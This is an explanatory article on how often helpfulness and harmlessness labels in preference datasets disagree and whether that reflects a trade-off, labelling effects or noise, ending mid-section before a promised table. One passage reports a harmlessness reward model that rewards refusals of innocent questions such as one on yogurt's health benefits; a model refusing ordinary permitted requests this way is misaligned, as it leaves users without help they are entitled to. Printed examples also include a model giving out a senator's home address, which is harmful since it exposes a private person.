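# How often helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree, and whether this shows a trade-off or noise

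## What are helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and when do they disagree?

Helpfulness and harmlessness labels are judgements about a language model's responses that developers collect to train the model. A helpfulness label records which of two responses better serves the user's request, and a harmlessness label records which is safer. Some datasets, such as PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University, have both labels for the same pair of responses, and the response labelled more helpful is often not the one labelled safer. These conflicts may reflect a real tension between the goals, since a full answer to a dangerous question is useful to the person asking but risky for everyone else. They may also come from the instructions annotators followed or from their mistakes. A developer who misreads such mistakes as a real tension may give up helpfulness or safety unnecessarily.

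### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the response the annotator preferred. Usually a model produces both responses and human labellers choose between them, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarises. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) was an early use of such data for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that crowdworkers in that earlier work judged each pair for only one of the two qualities, and that in the harmlessness task they wrote prompts likely to draw out harmful responses. Because no pair has both labels, data collected this way cannot show whether the labels would disagree on the same pair.

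Developers often use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any single response a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

The chance that an annotator prefers A depends only on the difference between A's score and B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning then rewards the language model for high-scoring responses and penalises it for drifting from the starting model.

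Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model itself can supply the score. A response scores highly if the model in training gives it a higher probability than a fixed reference copy does. The score also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, but this cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Each training step therefore makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other one, and the change is larger when the model's implicit scores rank the pair in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as the gains.

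Neither method has access to the reason behind a label. Random labelling mistakes mostly pull the scores of good and bad responses closer together, while a consistent bias in the labelling becomes part of the score.

### Two labels on one pair

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected both judgements on the same pairs of responses in two stages. First, annotators gave each response a safety meta-label of safe or unsafe, without comparing it with another response. They checked the response and its question together against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled the response safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Then they compared two responses to the same prompt and ranked them independently for helpfulness and harmlessness. This was meant to spare annotators from weighing the two goals against each other in a single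 choice.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Response B complies, and its answer is more complete and better organised. B is labelled more helpful and A more harmless, and the safety meta-labels are "safe" for A and "unsafe" for B.

In the helpfulness data, the "winning" response is the more helpful one, but in the harmlessness data it is the more *harmful* one, because *Safe RLHF* (2024) uses those labels to train a cost model. The paper's conference slides therefore list B, which is both more helpful and more harmful, as the winner in both entries. Anyone who compares the two fields without reversing one of them would count this conflict as agreement.

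The scheme follows that of *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset by the same group. *BeaverTails* required safe responses always to rank above unsafe ones in harmlessness. When exactly one response in a pair is safe, the safety meta-label therefore determines the harmlessness label. The annotator's own ranking determines it only when both responses are safe or both are unsafe, and both kinds of pair occur.

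A wrong meta-label can therefore affect more than one comparison. Dai and colleagues gathered three to six responses per prompt and formed every possible pair, giving 3 to 15 pairs per prompt. If one of six responses is misjudged, it appears in five of the 15 pairs. Annotators in the BeaverTails project could flag a meta-label that looked wrong, and the researchers then corrected the comparisons that depended on it.

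*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, with humans and AI annotating jointly. The dataset has 265,000 question–answer pairs with safety meta-labels and 166,800 preference pairs. Besides separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, it includes a single overall preference, for which annotators weighed the two together.

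### Conflicting pairs and the conflict rate

A pair of responses conflicts when one response is labelled better on one quality and the other is labelled better on another. The conflict rate is the share of pairs that conflict. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each label a value of −1 or 1, depending on which response is labelled better, and counts a pair as conflicting if any two of its labels differ. Under this definition, adding a label to the same pairs can raise the conflict rate but never lower it, so a rate computed over five qualities is not comparable with one computed over two.

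The definition also leaves no room for ties. Ties are unavoidable in a dataset such as HelpSteer, where annotators score each response separately on five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and two responses may well receive the same score. When Li and colleagues turned HelpSteer's correctness and verbosity scores into preference pairs, they excluded every pair with equal scores on either attribute. That is a reasonable choice, but it changes the result, as ten invented pairs make clear:

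| Pair | More helpful | Safer | Ties dropped | Ties count as agreement | Ties count as conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | conflict | conflict | conflict |
| 2 | A | A | agree | agree | agree |
| 3 | B | B | agree | agree | agree |
| 4 | B | A | conflict | conflict | conflict |
| 5 | A | tie | – | agree | conflict |
| 6 | A | A | agree | agree | agree |
| 7 | tie | B | – | agree | conflict |
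| 8 | B | A | conflict | conflict | conflict |
| 9 | B | tie | – | agree | conflict |
| 10 | B | B | agree | agree | agree |
| **Conflict rate** | | | **3 of 7 (43%)** | **3 of 10 (30%)** | **6 of 10 (60%)** |

The same judgements give a disagreement rate of 30% if ties count as agreement, 43% if ties are dropped, and 60% if ties count as disagreement. Dropping ties always gives a rate between the other two, or equal to one of them.

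The number of ties in a dataset depends partly on who labels it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual annotators called between 0% and 25.7% of comparisons ties. Ties are also hard to reconstruct afterwards. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested a system that predicts individual evaluators' choices on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with a neutral option. The system correctly predicted 36% of the neutral labels for harmlessness and 24% for helpfulness. For most of the rest, it predicted a preference for one side.

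If the labelling form doesn't allow ties, an annotator who sees no difference in safety between two responses must still pick one, and a random pick will contradict the helpfulness label half the time. Some of the conflicts in a forced-choice dataset may come from such ties.

### Disagreement between dimensions and between annotators

A conflict rate measures disagreement between two dimensions, while inter-annotator agreement measures how often different annotators give the same label to the same item on the same dimension. Either can be high or low regardless of the other. If two annotators both judge the refusal in the serial-killer example safer and the compliant answer more helpful, they agree completely, but the pair counts as a conflict. If instead one annotator prefers response A on both dimensions and the other prefers response B on both, neither annotator's labels conflict, even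 though the two annotators disagree on both dimensions.

Three statistics recur in this literature.

- Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label: if they choose the same response in 8 of 10 pairs, it is 80%.
- Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that chance alone would produce. It equals (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), so 80% observed agreement with 50% expected by chance gives (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.
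- Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 to 1: if every extra point of verbosity came with an extra half point of helpfulness, r would be 1.

The correction for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators each call 90% of responses safe, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 80% would give a kappa slightly below zero. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against relying on percent agreement for this kind of analysis. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for larger groups. The papers behind the Peking University datasets, however, report agreement as percentages. These are roughly 60 to 70% for the two rankings, low enough that many of the labels could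 be wrong.

High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, either. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers pursued agreement so intently that the annotators consistently put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series, which few viewers would have done.

### Three explanations and what relabelling would show

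A *trade-off* exists when no available response can do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. A conflicting pair shows only that neither of its two responses beats the other on both goals. A third available response might beat them both, and Li and colleagues built their training method on finding such responses. Establishing a trade-off requires showing that the two responses lie on the Pareto front, the set of responses that cannot be improved on one goal without loss on the other.

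A *systematic labelling effect* is a consistent pattern in the labels caused by the instructions or by annotators' habits. It could come from the rule that safe responses must rank above unsafe ones, or from an annotator's fixed belief that helpful responses are long.

*Label noise* is random error, which would change if someone labelled the same item again. Kraus and Kroll use "noise" more broadly, for any unwanted variation that hides the true label, including variation caused by unclear guidelines. Here it means only random error, because collecting more labels per pair will average out random error but will not fix unclear guidelines.

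The three explanations lead to different expectations if annotators label the same pairs a second time:

| Main cause of the conflicts | Same annotators, same instructions | New annotators, same instructions | Same two questions, rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | The same pairs conflict | The same pairs conflict | The same pairs conflict |
| Systematic labelling effect | The same pairs conflict | The same pairs conflict if the instructions are the cause; other pairs if personal habits are | Conflicts disappear or move if the instructions are the cause |
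| Label noise | Many labels flip and other pairs conflict | Many labels flip and other pairs conflict | Many labels flip and other pairs conflict |

The comparison has to check whether the same pairs conflict in both rounds, because the overall conflict rate can be stable even when the labels are random. If annotators tossed a coin for every label, about half of all pairs would conflict in each round, but only about half of the pairs that conflicted in the first round would conflict again in the second. With a pure trade-off, nearly all of those pairs would conflict again.

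Repeating the labeling under the same instructions can thus expose noise, but it cannot distinguish a trade-off from a systematic effect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass any consistency test while measuring something other than what the researchers intended.

The same paper shows how much one annotator's ratings of the same text can vary. One annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral response about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The team picked these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the cases do not show how common such inconsistency is.

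Labels are probably least stable when the choice is close. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), an annotator graded images for cloud and visibility, then relabelled 232 of them three months later and changed 54% of the exact labels. But of the 161 images that received a visibility grade both times, 94% stayed within one grade of the original. If preference pairs behave the same way, most conflicts caused by label noise should occur when the two responses are nearly equal in quality, and few should occur in cases as clear as the refusal and the compliant answer.

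Real datasets may well mix all three causes, and random error can be hard to distinguish from systematic error. In one set of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Averaging over annotators does not remove errors of that kind.

The direct test is seldom possible with existing data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. The larger version of BeaverTails averages 3.34 annotations per question–answer pair, but these come from different crowdworkers, so we can't use them to tell one person's inconsistency from a stable difference between people.

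## How often is the more helpful response the less safe one?

Li and colleagues found that the more helpful response was the less safe one in 53.83% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a set of about 10,000 preference pairs from Peking University. Figures from other data range from 4% to 74%, largely because they measure different things. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) use reward models to judge both helpfulness and safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares clinicians' overall preferences with the same clinicians' safety scores.

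| Data | Source of the responses | Who or what judged them | Treatment of ties | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF-10K (Li and colleagues, who call it BeaverTails-10k) | Responses supplied with the dataset | Human annotators | Every label is −1 or 1; ties not discussed | 53.83% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, pairs chosen by the method OGC-DPO (Vu and colleagues) | Three models in training: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | A reward model and a cost model | A conflict needs score differences with opposite signs | 50–60% |
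| BeaverTails prompts (Lee and colleagues) | A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | Two reward models | Not discussed | 73.9% |
| HH-RLHF prompts (Lee and colleagues) | A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | Two reward models | Not discussed | 74.0% |
| Clinical questions (Elhassan and colleagues) | 13 language models | Clinicians: overall preference against harmlessness score | Equal scores count as agreement / dropped / count as conflict | 4.0% / 6.9% / 46.0% |

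Only the first row compares a human helpfulness label with a human harmlessness label on the same pair. The two rates from Lee and colleagues are 100% minus the agreement they report, and the last two clinical rates are calculated from the published percentages.

### What the 53.83% figure covers

The 53.83% and the 73.9% in the table come from different data, although both source papers write "BeaverTails". Lee and colleagues used the dataset published under that name. Li and colleagues cite the BeaverTails paper for their data, but their footnote links to a download called PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. Their test questions come from a set they call BeaverTails-30k, and that footnote links to PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The mix-up is understandable, since Ji and colleagues describe BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF as sibling projects.

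The figure does not apply to the full PKU-SafeRLHF release either, which has newly generated prompts and responses and was labeled jointly by humans and AI. Anyone could count the conflicts in that release from its public files.

With 10,000 independent pairs, sampling error would be about one percentage point either way, but the real margin is probably wider because some pairs share a prompt or a response. Ties are a larger source of uncertainty, since Li and colleagues do not say whether annotators could report them. If a fifth of the pairs were equally safe and annotators had to pick a safer response anyway, about 10 of the 53.83 points would come from arbitrary picks.

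Reading the harmlessness field backwards, a known risk with data from this group, would turn a true conflict rate of 46.17% into 53.83%. At 46.17%, conflicts would still be common, but the labels would agree more often than they disagree. Both rates are close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the total alone is little evidence of what causes the conflicts.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which Bai and colleagues collected, cannot supply a comparable rate because its helpfulness and harmlessness labels belong to different conversations. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 9,000 training pairs from each of the helpfulness and harmlessness parts and found that only 0.86% of the prompts matched exactly. No pair appeared in both parts with opposite labels, but this is expected when the parts share almost no pairs, so it is not evidence that the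 two kinds of label agree.

Bhandari and colleagues also report "no exact flips" for PKU-SafeRLHF, apparently because they drew their helpfulness and harmlessness training sets separately. If both sets had contained the same 9,000 pairs, the 53.83% conflict rate reported by Li and colleagues would have produced more than 4,800 flips. The entry should therefore not be read as a conflict rate of zero, which would contradict Li and colleagues.

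### Why rates from reward models are hard to compare

Vu and colleagues' 50–60% describes pairs picked by an algorithm that tends to choose conflicting ones, so it is weak confirmation of Li and colleagues' figure, although the two are similar.

OGC-DPO is a form of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. In each of six rounds, the model being trained writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 candidate pairs. The algorithm then selects 300 labels to collect. Each label covers one pair and one objective, so a pair may be labelled for helpfulness, harmlessness or both.

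To choose, OGC-DPO gives every possible purchase a score:

score = |q − p| × novelty

Here q is the probability that the model in training prefers response A, and p is the estimated probability that the label for a given objective will go to A. The novelty term is larger when the label would push the model in a direction that earlier labels for that objective have not covered.

Suppose the estimates are 80% for helpfulness and 20% for harmlessness, so the two labels will probably conflict. Whatever value q takes, it is at least 30 points from one of the estimates, so at least one label keeps a high score unless its direction is already well covered. If both estimates are 80%, both gaps disappear once q reaches 80%. As training proceeds, pairs whose labels agree therefore stop being candidates, while conflicting pairs remain.

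The first round is an exception, because the method has no estimates yet and collects 150 random labels for each objective. A rate for that round alone would be much closer to a population rate for these models' responses. Selection may have a large effect. On HelpSteer, 58–80% of the pairs OGC-DPO chose were conflicting, more than three times the highest rate Li and colleagues found in that dataset's human labels, though the responses and the source of the labels also differed.

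The labels are a second reason for caution. Vu and colleagues used the reward and cost models released with *Safe RLHF* to score helpfulness and harmlessness respectively, reversing the sign of the cost scores so that higher means safer. Dai and colleagues trained both models on Peking University preference data, so any habits of the original annotators may reappear in the scores.

The scores also turn tiny differences between responses into conflicts. In one example, two responses to a request for a senator's home address end with the same refusal sentence. One leads by 0.25 points on helpfulness and the other by 2.69 on harmlessness, so the pair counts as a conflict, though a human annotator would probably have called it a tie. Vu and colleagues call the conflict uninformative and say it reflects phrasing.

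Lee and colleagues' figures do not have this selection problem. They scored responses from a language model they had not yet trained for either goal, using one reward model trained on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels and another trained on its harmlessness labels. The two reward models ranked only 26.0% of response pairs the same way on HH-RLHF prompts and 26.1% on BeaverTails prompts, whereas random rankings would agree half the time. The measure does not always produce strong disagreement. For summaries, scores for overall quality and for faithfulness to the original text ranked 43.6% of pairs the same way.

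The opposition is far stronger in the reward models than in the human labels. Disagreement exceeds agreement by 48 points on BeaverTails prompts, compared with 8 points in Li and colleagues' count. One possible reason is that a reward model averages over thousands of labels, which smooths out random mistakes that would obscure a real opposition. But the reward models may also exaggerate it. Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness model rewards refusals of innocent questions, such as one about yogurt's health benefits. A second harmlessness model, kept out of training, penalised the same refusals.

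That quirk may affect the totals. The two datasets have almost identical rates of disagreement, although Lee and colleagues describe the BeaverTails prompts as harmful, while HH-RLHF also contains everyday questions. If dangerous requests were the main source of disagreement, BeaverTails should have a higher rate. The similar rates suggest that much of the disagreement comes from how the two models score refusals and detailed answers in general.

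Lee and colleagues also do not say that both responses in a pair must answer the same prompt. If they mixed prompts, a detailed answer to a question about burglary and a brief reply to a greeting could count as a conflict, although no annotator would compare the two. The 74% would then partly reflect differences between prompts.

### Pairs with no, one or two unsafe responses

A single conflict rate combines three kinds of pair, which the safety meta-labels separate. If s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the shares of pairs with no, one and two unsafe responses, and c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the conflict rates within those groups, then:

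conflict rate = s₀c₀ + s₁c₁ + s₂c₂

Li and colleagues report only the total, so the six values on the right are unknown. If annotators follow the rule that a safe response always ranks above an unsafe one, c₁ is the share of pairs in the middle group in which the unsafe response won on helpfulness. Even if the unsafe response won every time, the middle group would have to make up 53.83% of the dataset to account for the total by itself.

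The responses and scores that Vu and colleagues print include examples of all three groups. Dai and colleagues trained the cost model so that the sign of its score shows whether a response is safe. After the reversal, a positive harmlessness score means safe and a negative one means unsafe. In each row below, the first response scores higher on helpfulness and the second on harmlessness.

| Unsafe responses | Request | First response | Second response | Helpfulness scores | Harmlessness scores |
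|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Help with a phishing website | Refuses, but offers guidance on building a legitimate site | Refuses and warns of legal consequences | 11.81 and −5.06 | 12.31 and 18.50 |
| None | A senator's home address | Refuses | Refuses in nearly the same way | 1.48 and 1.23 | 9.50 and 12.19 |
| One | A senator's home address | Gives an address | Refuses | 9.63 and −0.46 | −30.25 and 15.13 |
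| Two | What Silk Road on the dark web was | Gives the correct launch year | Gives a wrong year and invents the founders | 20.75 and 15.19 | −9.62 and −7.41 |

Only the third row shows the conflict people usually have in mind, between complying with a dangerous request and refusing it. In the phishing example, both answers are safe, but one is much more useful. The Silk Road example casts doubt on the scores, because the cost model rates both replies as unsafe even though an encyclopedia would answer the question. A conflict rate counts all four rows equally.

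The mix of pairs can change the total even if annotators judge each kind in exactly the same way. The following numbers are invented:

| Kind of pair | Conflict rate within the group | Share of dataset A | Share of dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe response | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| One unsafe response | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Two unsafe responses | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| **Total conflict rate** | | **64%** | **44%** |

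Dataset builders influence this mix through the prompts they choose. Language models wrote most of the prompts in the full PKU-SafeRLHF release (63.6% came from Alpaca3-70B and 14.0% from WizardLM-30B-Uncensored). Ji and colleagues generated prompts separately for each category of harm and asked for versions ranging from minor to severe. As a result, many requests in the dataset could be dangerous to answer fully. Everyday use of an assistant would include far fewer such requests, and probably fewer conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness.

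The responding models matter just as much. Ji and colleagues deliberately used Llama models that they had fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, rather than chat models. Such models comply with many requests that a safety-trained model would refuse. For each prompt, they generated one response at the default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes the output more varied. They then kept high-quality responses that differed from one another in wording. This procedure probably makes a refusal more likely to be paired with a compliant answer.

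Bhandari and colleagues' description of the full release partly fits this. They report that many harmlessness pairs in their sample contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe response, and that the responses chosen as more helpful were mostly benign. If the second observation holds for pairs with exactly one unsafe response, the unsafe one is seldom chosen as more helpful, and the full release could have a lower conflict rate than the 10K set. They give no count for either observation.

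Safety-trained models probably produce more pairs in which both responses are refusals. In three of the four PKU-SafeRLHF conflicts that Vu and colleagues discuss, both responses have positive harmlessness scores. They chose the four as illustrations, so the proportion may not be typical. Still, the 53.83% in the human labels and the 50–60% in the reward-model scores could reflect quite different kinds of disagreement.

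### Clinicians' preferences and their own safety scores

The rate is much lower for medical questions. Elhassan and colleagues used data from MOOVE, an online platform on which clinicians evaluate language models. The clinicians chose the better of two responses to a clinical prompt without knowing which models had written them. They also scored responses from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness, which meant avoiding dangerous recommendations. A negative score marked a clinically meaningful failure.

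The full dataset contains 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The researchers compared choices with scores using 5,168 comparisons with complete data, in which the same clinician chose between the two responses and scored both. Not every comparison included every criterion.

| Criterion | Comparisons | Chosen response scored lower | Equal scores | Chosen response scored higher |
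|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 3,807 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Clinicians chose the response they considered less safe in 4.0% of comparisons, or 6.9% when ties on safety are excluded. Elhassan and colleagues put more weight on the 46.0% of comparisons in which the chosen response was no safer than the other, and on the 19.8% in which it had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria. But in most of that 46.0%, the two responses had equal safety scores, so the clinician had to choose on other grounds and the choice did not conflict with safety.

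The paper's title calls preference a poor proxy for clinical safety. The paired scores support the weaker claim that preference often carries no information about safety, though the preferred response is seldom the less safe one. Preference looks like a worse guide when models are compared. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing harmlessness score in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second in preference. But the models did not all face the same cases, and the researchers warn against comparing these figures directly.

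Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features of the responses predicted the clinicians' choices. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features add nothing and approaches 1 as prediction becomes perfect. Differences in accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, and differences in length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588. All the features together, including two for cautious behaviour that added almost nothing, reached only 0.731. The two main groups must therefore overlap heavily, meaning the safer and more accurate response was often also the clearer or more complete one. Because of this overlap, the paper's finding that surface features explain slightly more than safety does not show that clinicians put style first.

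The study's rate is so far below 53.83% partly because clinicians gave an overall preference, which could already take safety into account, whereas the Peking University annotators judged helpfulness separately. The same clinician also made the choice and assigned the scores, and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

The subject matter probably has the largest effect on how often the more helpful response is the less safe one. A dangerous answer to a clinical question is usually a bad answer, because it could harm the patient the clinician is trying to help. When someone asks for help with a crime, the victim is usually someone else, so a dangerous answer can still help the person asking.

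Reversing even a small share of choices can change how models rank. Elhassan and colleagues switched the winner wherever a clinician gave the rejected response a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy, then re-ranked the models. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, this rule would change between 4.0% and 6.1% of the choices. Several of the more cautious models moved up.

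## How do HelpSteer's attributes relate, and does verbosity conflict with helpfulness?

Verbosity correlates only weakly with helpfulness in HelpSteer and hardly at all in its successor, HelpSteer2, but neither result means that the two conflict. HelpSteer's five attributes do not include harmlessness, so the dataset has no rate of disagreement between helpfulness and harmlessness to compare with PKU-SafeRLHF's. It does show how often two judgements of the same responses can disagree when safety is not the issue.

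### Two datasets with the same five attributes

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA built both datasets. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, introduced the five attributes, with a scale from 0 to 4 for each:

- Helpfulness is the overall usefulness of the response.
- Correctness covers both factual accuracy and completeness.
- Coherence means clarity and consistency.
- Complexity runs from language a child can understand to language only an expert would use.
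- Verbosity runs from the shortest possible answer to a long and detailed one, relative to what the user would expect.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept these attributes but changed most other parts of the design:

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompts | Business tasks, many with a reference text | Questions that ChatGPT users had shared online |
| Source of responses | One 43-billion-parameter model | Several models and some human writers |
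| Responses per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Scored responses | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Annotators, all in the US | About 200 | About 1,000 |
| Annotators per response | 1 | At least 3 |
| Rating procedure | Each response on its own | Both responses one after the other |
| Average response length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |

Later releases don't include comparable correlations. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons of the response pairs in HelpSteer2, which are useful mainly as evidence about ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) published 40,476 new pairs, each with an overall preference from −3 to 3. Its guidelines still describe the five attributes, but an overall preference cannot show how the attributes relate.

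### Why the correlations changed

The table below gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness. The last three columns are calculated from the published correlations and standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average.

| Attribute | r in HelpSteer | r in HelpSteer2 | r expected from the change in spread alone | Helpfulness per point, HelpSteer | Helpfulness per point, HelpSteer2 |
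|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.8525 | 0.9430 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.6348 | 0.4979 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.2361 | 0.1805 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

"Helpfulness per point" is the average difference in helpfulness that goes with a one-point difference in the attribute. The expected correlation comes from a standard formula, in which u is the attribute's standard deviation in HelpSteer2 divided by that in HelpSteer:

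expected r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula assumes that the attribute's relationship with helpfulness is a straight line and that neither the line nor the scatter around it has changed.

Wang and colleagues suggest that coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness because the stronger models behind HelpSteer2 nearly always write coherently. Average coherence rose from 3.30 in HelpSteer to 3.64 out of 4 in HelpSteer2, and its standard deviation fell from 0.77 to 0.65. When most responses score close to the maximum, coherence cannot explain much of the variation in helpfulness. This accounts for about half of the drop in predictive strength, and the rest arises because helpfulness varied more for reasons unrelated to coherence. Although coherence was a weaker predictor in HelpSteer2, each one-point drop in coherence went with a larger drop in helpfulness (0.97 points, compared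 with 0.81 in HelpSteer).

The HelpSteer2 paper similarly explains the rise in correctness's correlation with helpfulness by saying that factual accuracy matters more once nearly all responses are coherent. But correctness scores were also more spread out in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, which by itself would raise the correlation to about 0.90. Combining several annotators' ratings probably raised it further, since random errors partly cancel out.

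Correctness was already by far the best predictor of helpfulness in the original dataset. In Wang and colleagues' regression, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (its correlation of 0.8525, squared), so the other three add only 0.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues stress that every attribute made a statistically significant contribution, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny contribution can be significant. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63 mostly because coherent responses also tend to be correct.

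The HelpSteer2 paper attributes the weaker correlations of complexity and verbosity with helpfulness to both qualities influencing annotators' helpfulness ratings less than before, but the figures support this only for verbosity. Complexity's correlation fell mostly because its scores were less spread out, and each point of complexity went with slightly more helpfulness than before. Verbosity scores were also less spread out, but that alone would have reduced the correlation only to 0.21. The helpfulness that went with each point of verbosity also fell by more than half.

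Even so, the responses may have changed rather than the annotators. HelpSteer2's responses are on average three times as long as HelpSteer's, and extra detail improves a terse answer more than one that is already full. The researchers' experience with SteerLM, a method for training a model to write responses with requested attribute scores, fits this explanation. They requested the maximum verbosity of 4 with HelpSteer, but got better responses with HelpSteer2 by requesting 2 for both verbosity and complexity. They attribute this to the longer and more complex responses in the new data.

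### From a correlation to an expected conflict rate

A correlation and a conflict rate are on different scales, but a simple formula links them. For each pair, subtract one response's scores from the other's, which gives one difference in helpfulness and one in, say, verbosity. If these differences jointly follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation r, then:

share of pairs ordered oppositely = arccos(r) / π

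The formula follows from a geometric argument. When both differences are rescaled to the same spread, the verbosity difference equals r times the helpfulness difference plus √(1 − r²) times an independent random number. If the helpfulness difference and the random number are the coordinates of a point, every direction from the centre is equally likely. Each difference changes sign across its own line through the centre, and the angle between the two lines is arccos(r). The differences have opposite signs in two wedges of that angle, which together cover 2 arccos(r) of the circle's 2π, or a share of arccos(r)/π.

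| Compared with helpfulness | Expected conflict rate, HelpSteer | Expected conflict rate, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 18% | 11% |
| Coherence | 28% | 33% |
| Complexity | 42% | 44% |
| Verbosity | 42% | 48% |

Two unrelated scores would conflict in 50% of pairs, so a 48% conflict rate can occur without any opposition between verbosity and helpfulness. The formula can also convert a conflict rate into a correlation. The 53.83% that Li and colleagues found for helpfulness and harmlessness corresponds to a correlation of only −0.12, while the 74% from Lee and colleagues' reward models corresponds to −0.68.

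These conversions are rough, mainly because the published correlations pool responses to different prompts, whereas a conflict rate compares responses to the same prompt. The two can even point in opposite directions, as four invented responses show:

| Prompt | Response | Verbosity | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | B | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 2 |

For both prompts, the more verbose response is the more helpful one, so no pair conflicts. But the correlation across all four responses is −0.32, because the responses to the second prompt are longer and less helpful. From that correlation, the formula would predict a conflict rate of 60%. The correlation within prompts could be calculated from HelpSteer's public data.

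The formula also assumes that scores never tie, but ties are common on a five-point scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the second response had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, which leaves about 27% tied. Some of these ties hide real differences. When Wang and colleagues had annotators compare the responses directly, without the option of a tie, they consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. However, the guidelines called for choosing the shorter answer when two were otherwise equal, so some of those preferences may reflect length alone.

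### Do ties explain the low conflict rates in HelpSteer?

Li and colleagues report much lower conflict rates for HelpSteer than the correlations imply: 11.86% with three attributes, 15.89% with four and 17.94% with five. A pair counts as conflicting if any two attributes disagree, so the five-attribute rate includes every conflict between helpfulness and verbosity. Those conflicts alone should occur in about 42% of pairs. The paper does not name the attributes in the smaller sets, but if the set of three was helpfulness, correctness and coherence, its rate should have been at least 28%.

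Ties could account for the gap, depending on how the researchers counted them. The next table starts from HelpSteer's correlation of 0.2555 between verbosity and helpfulness and assumes that the smallest differences on each attribute become ties:

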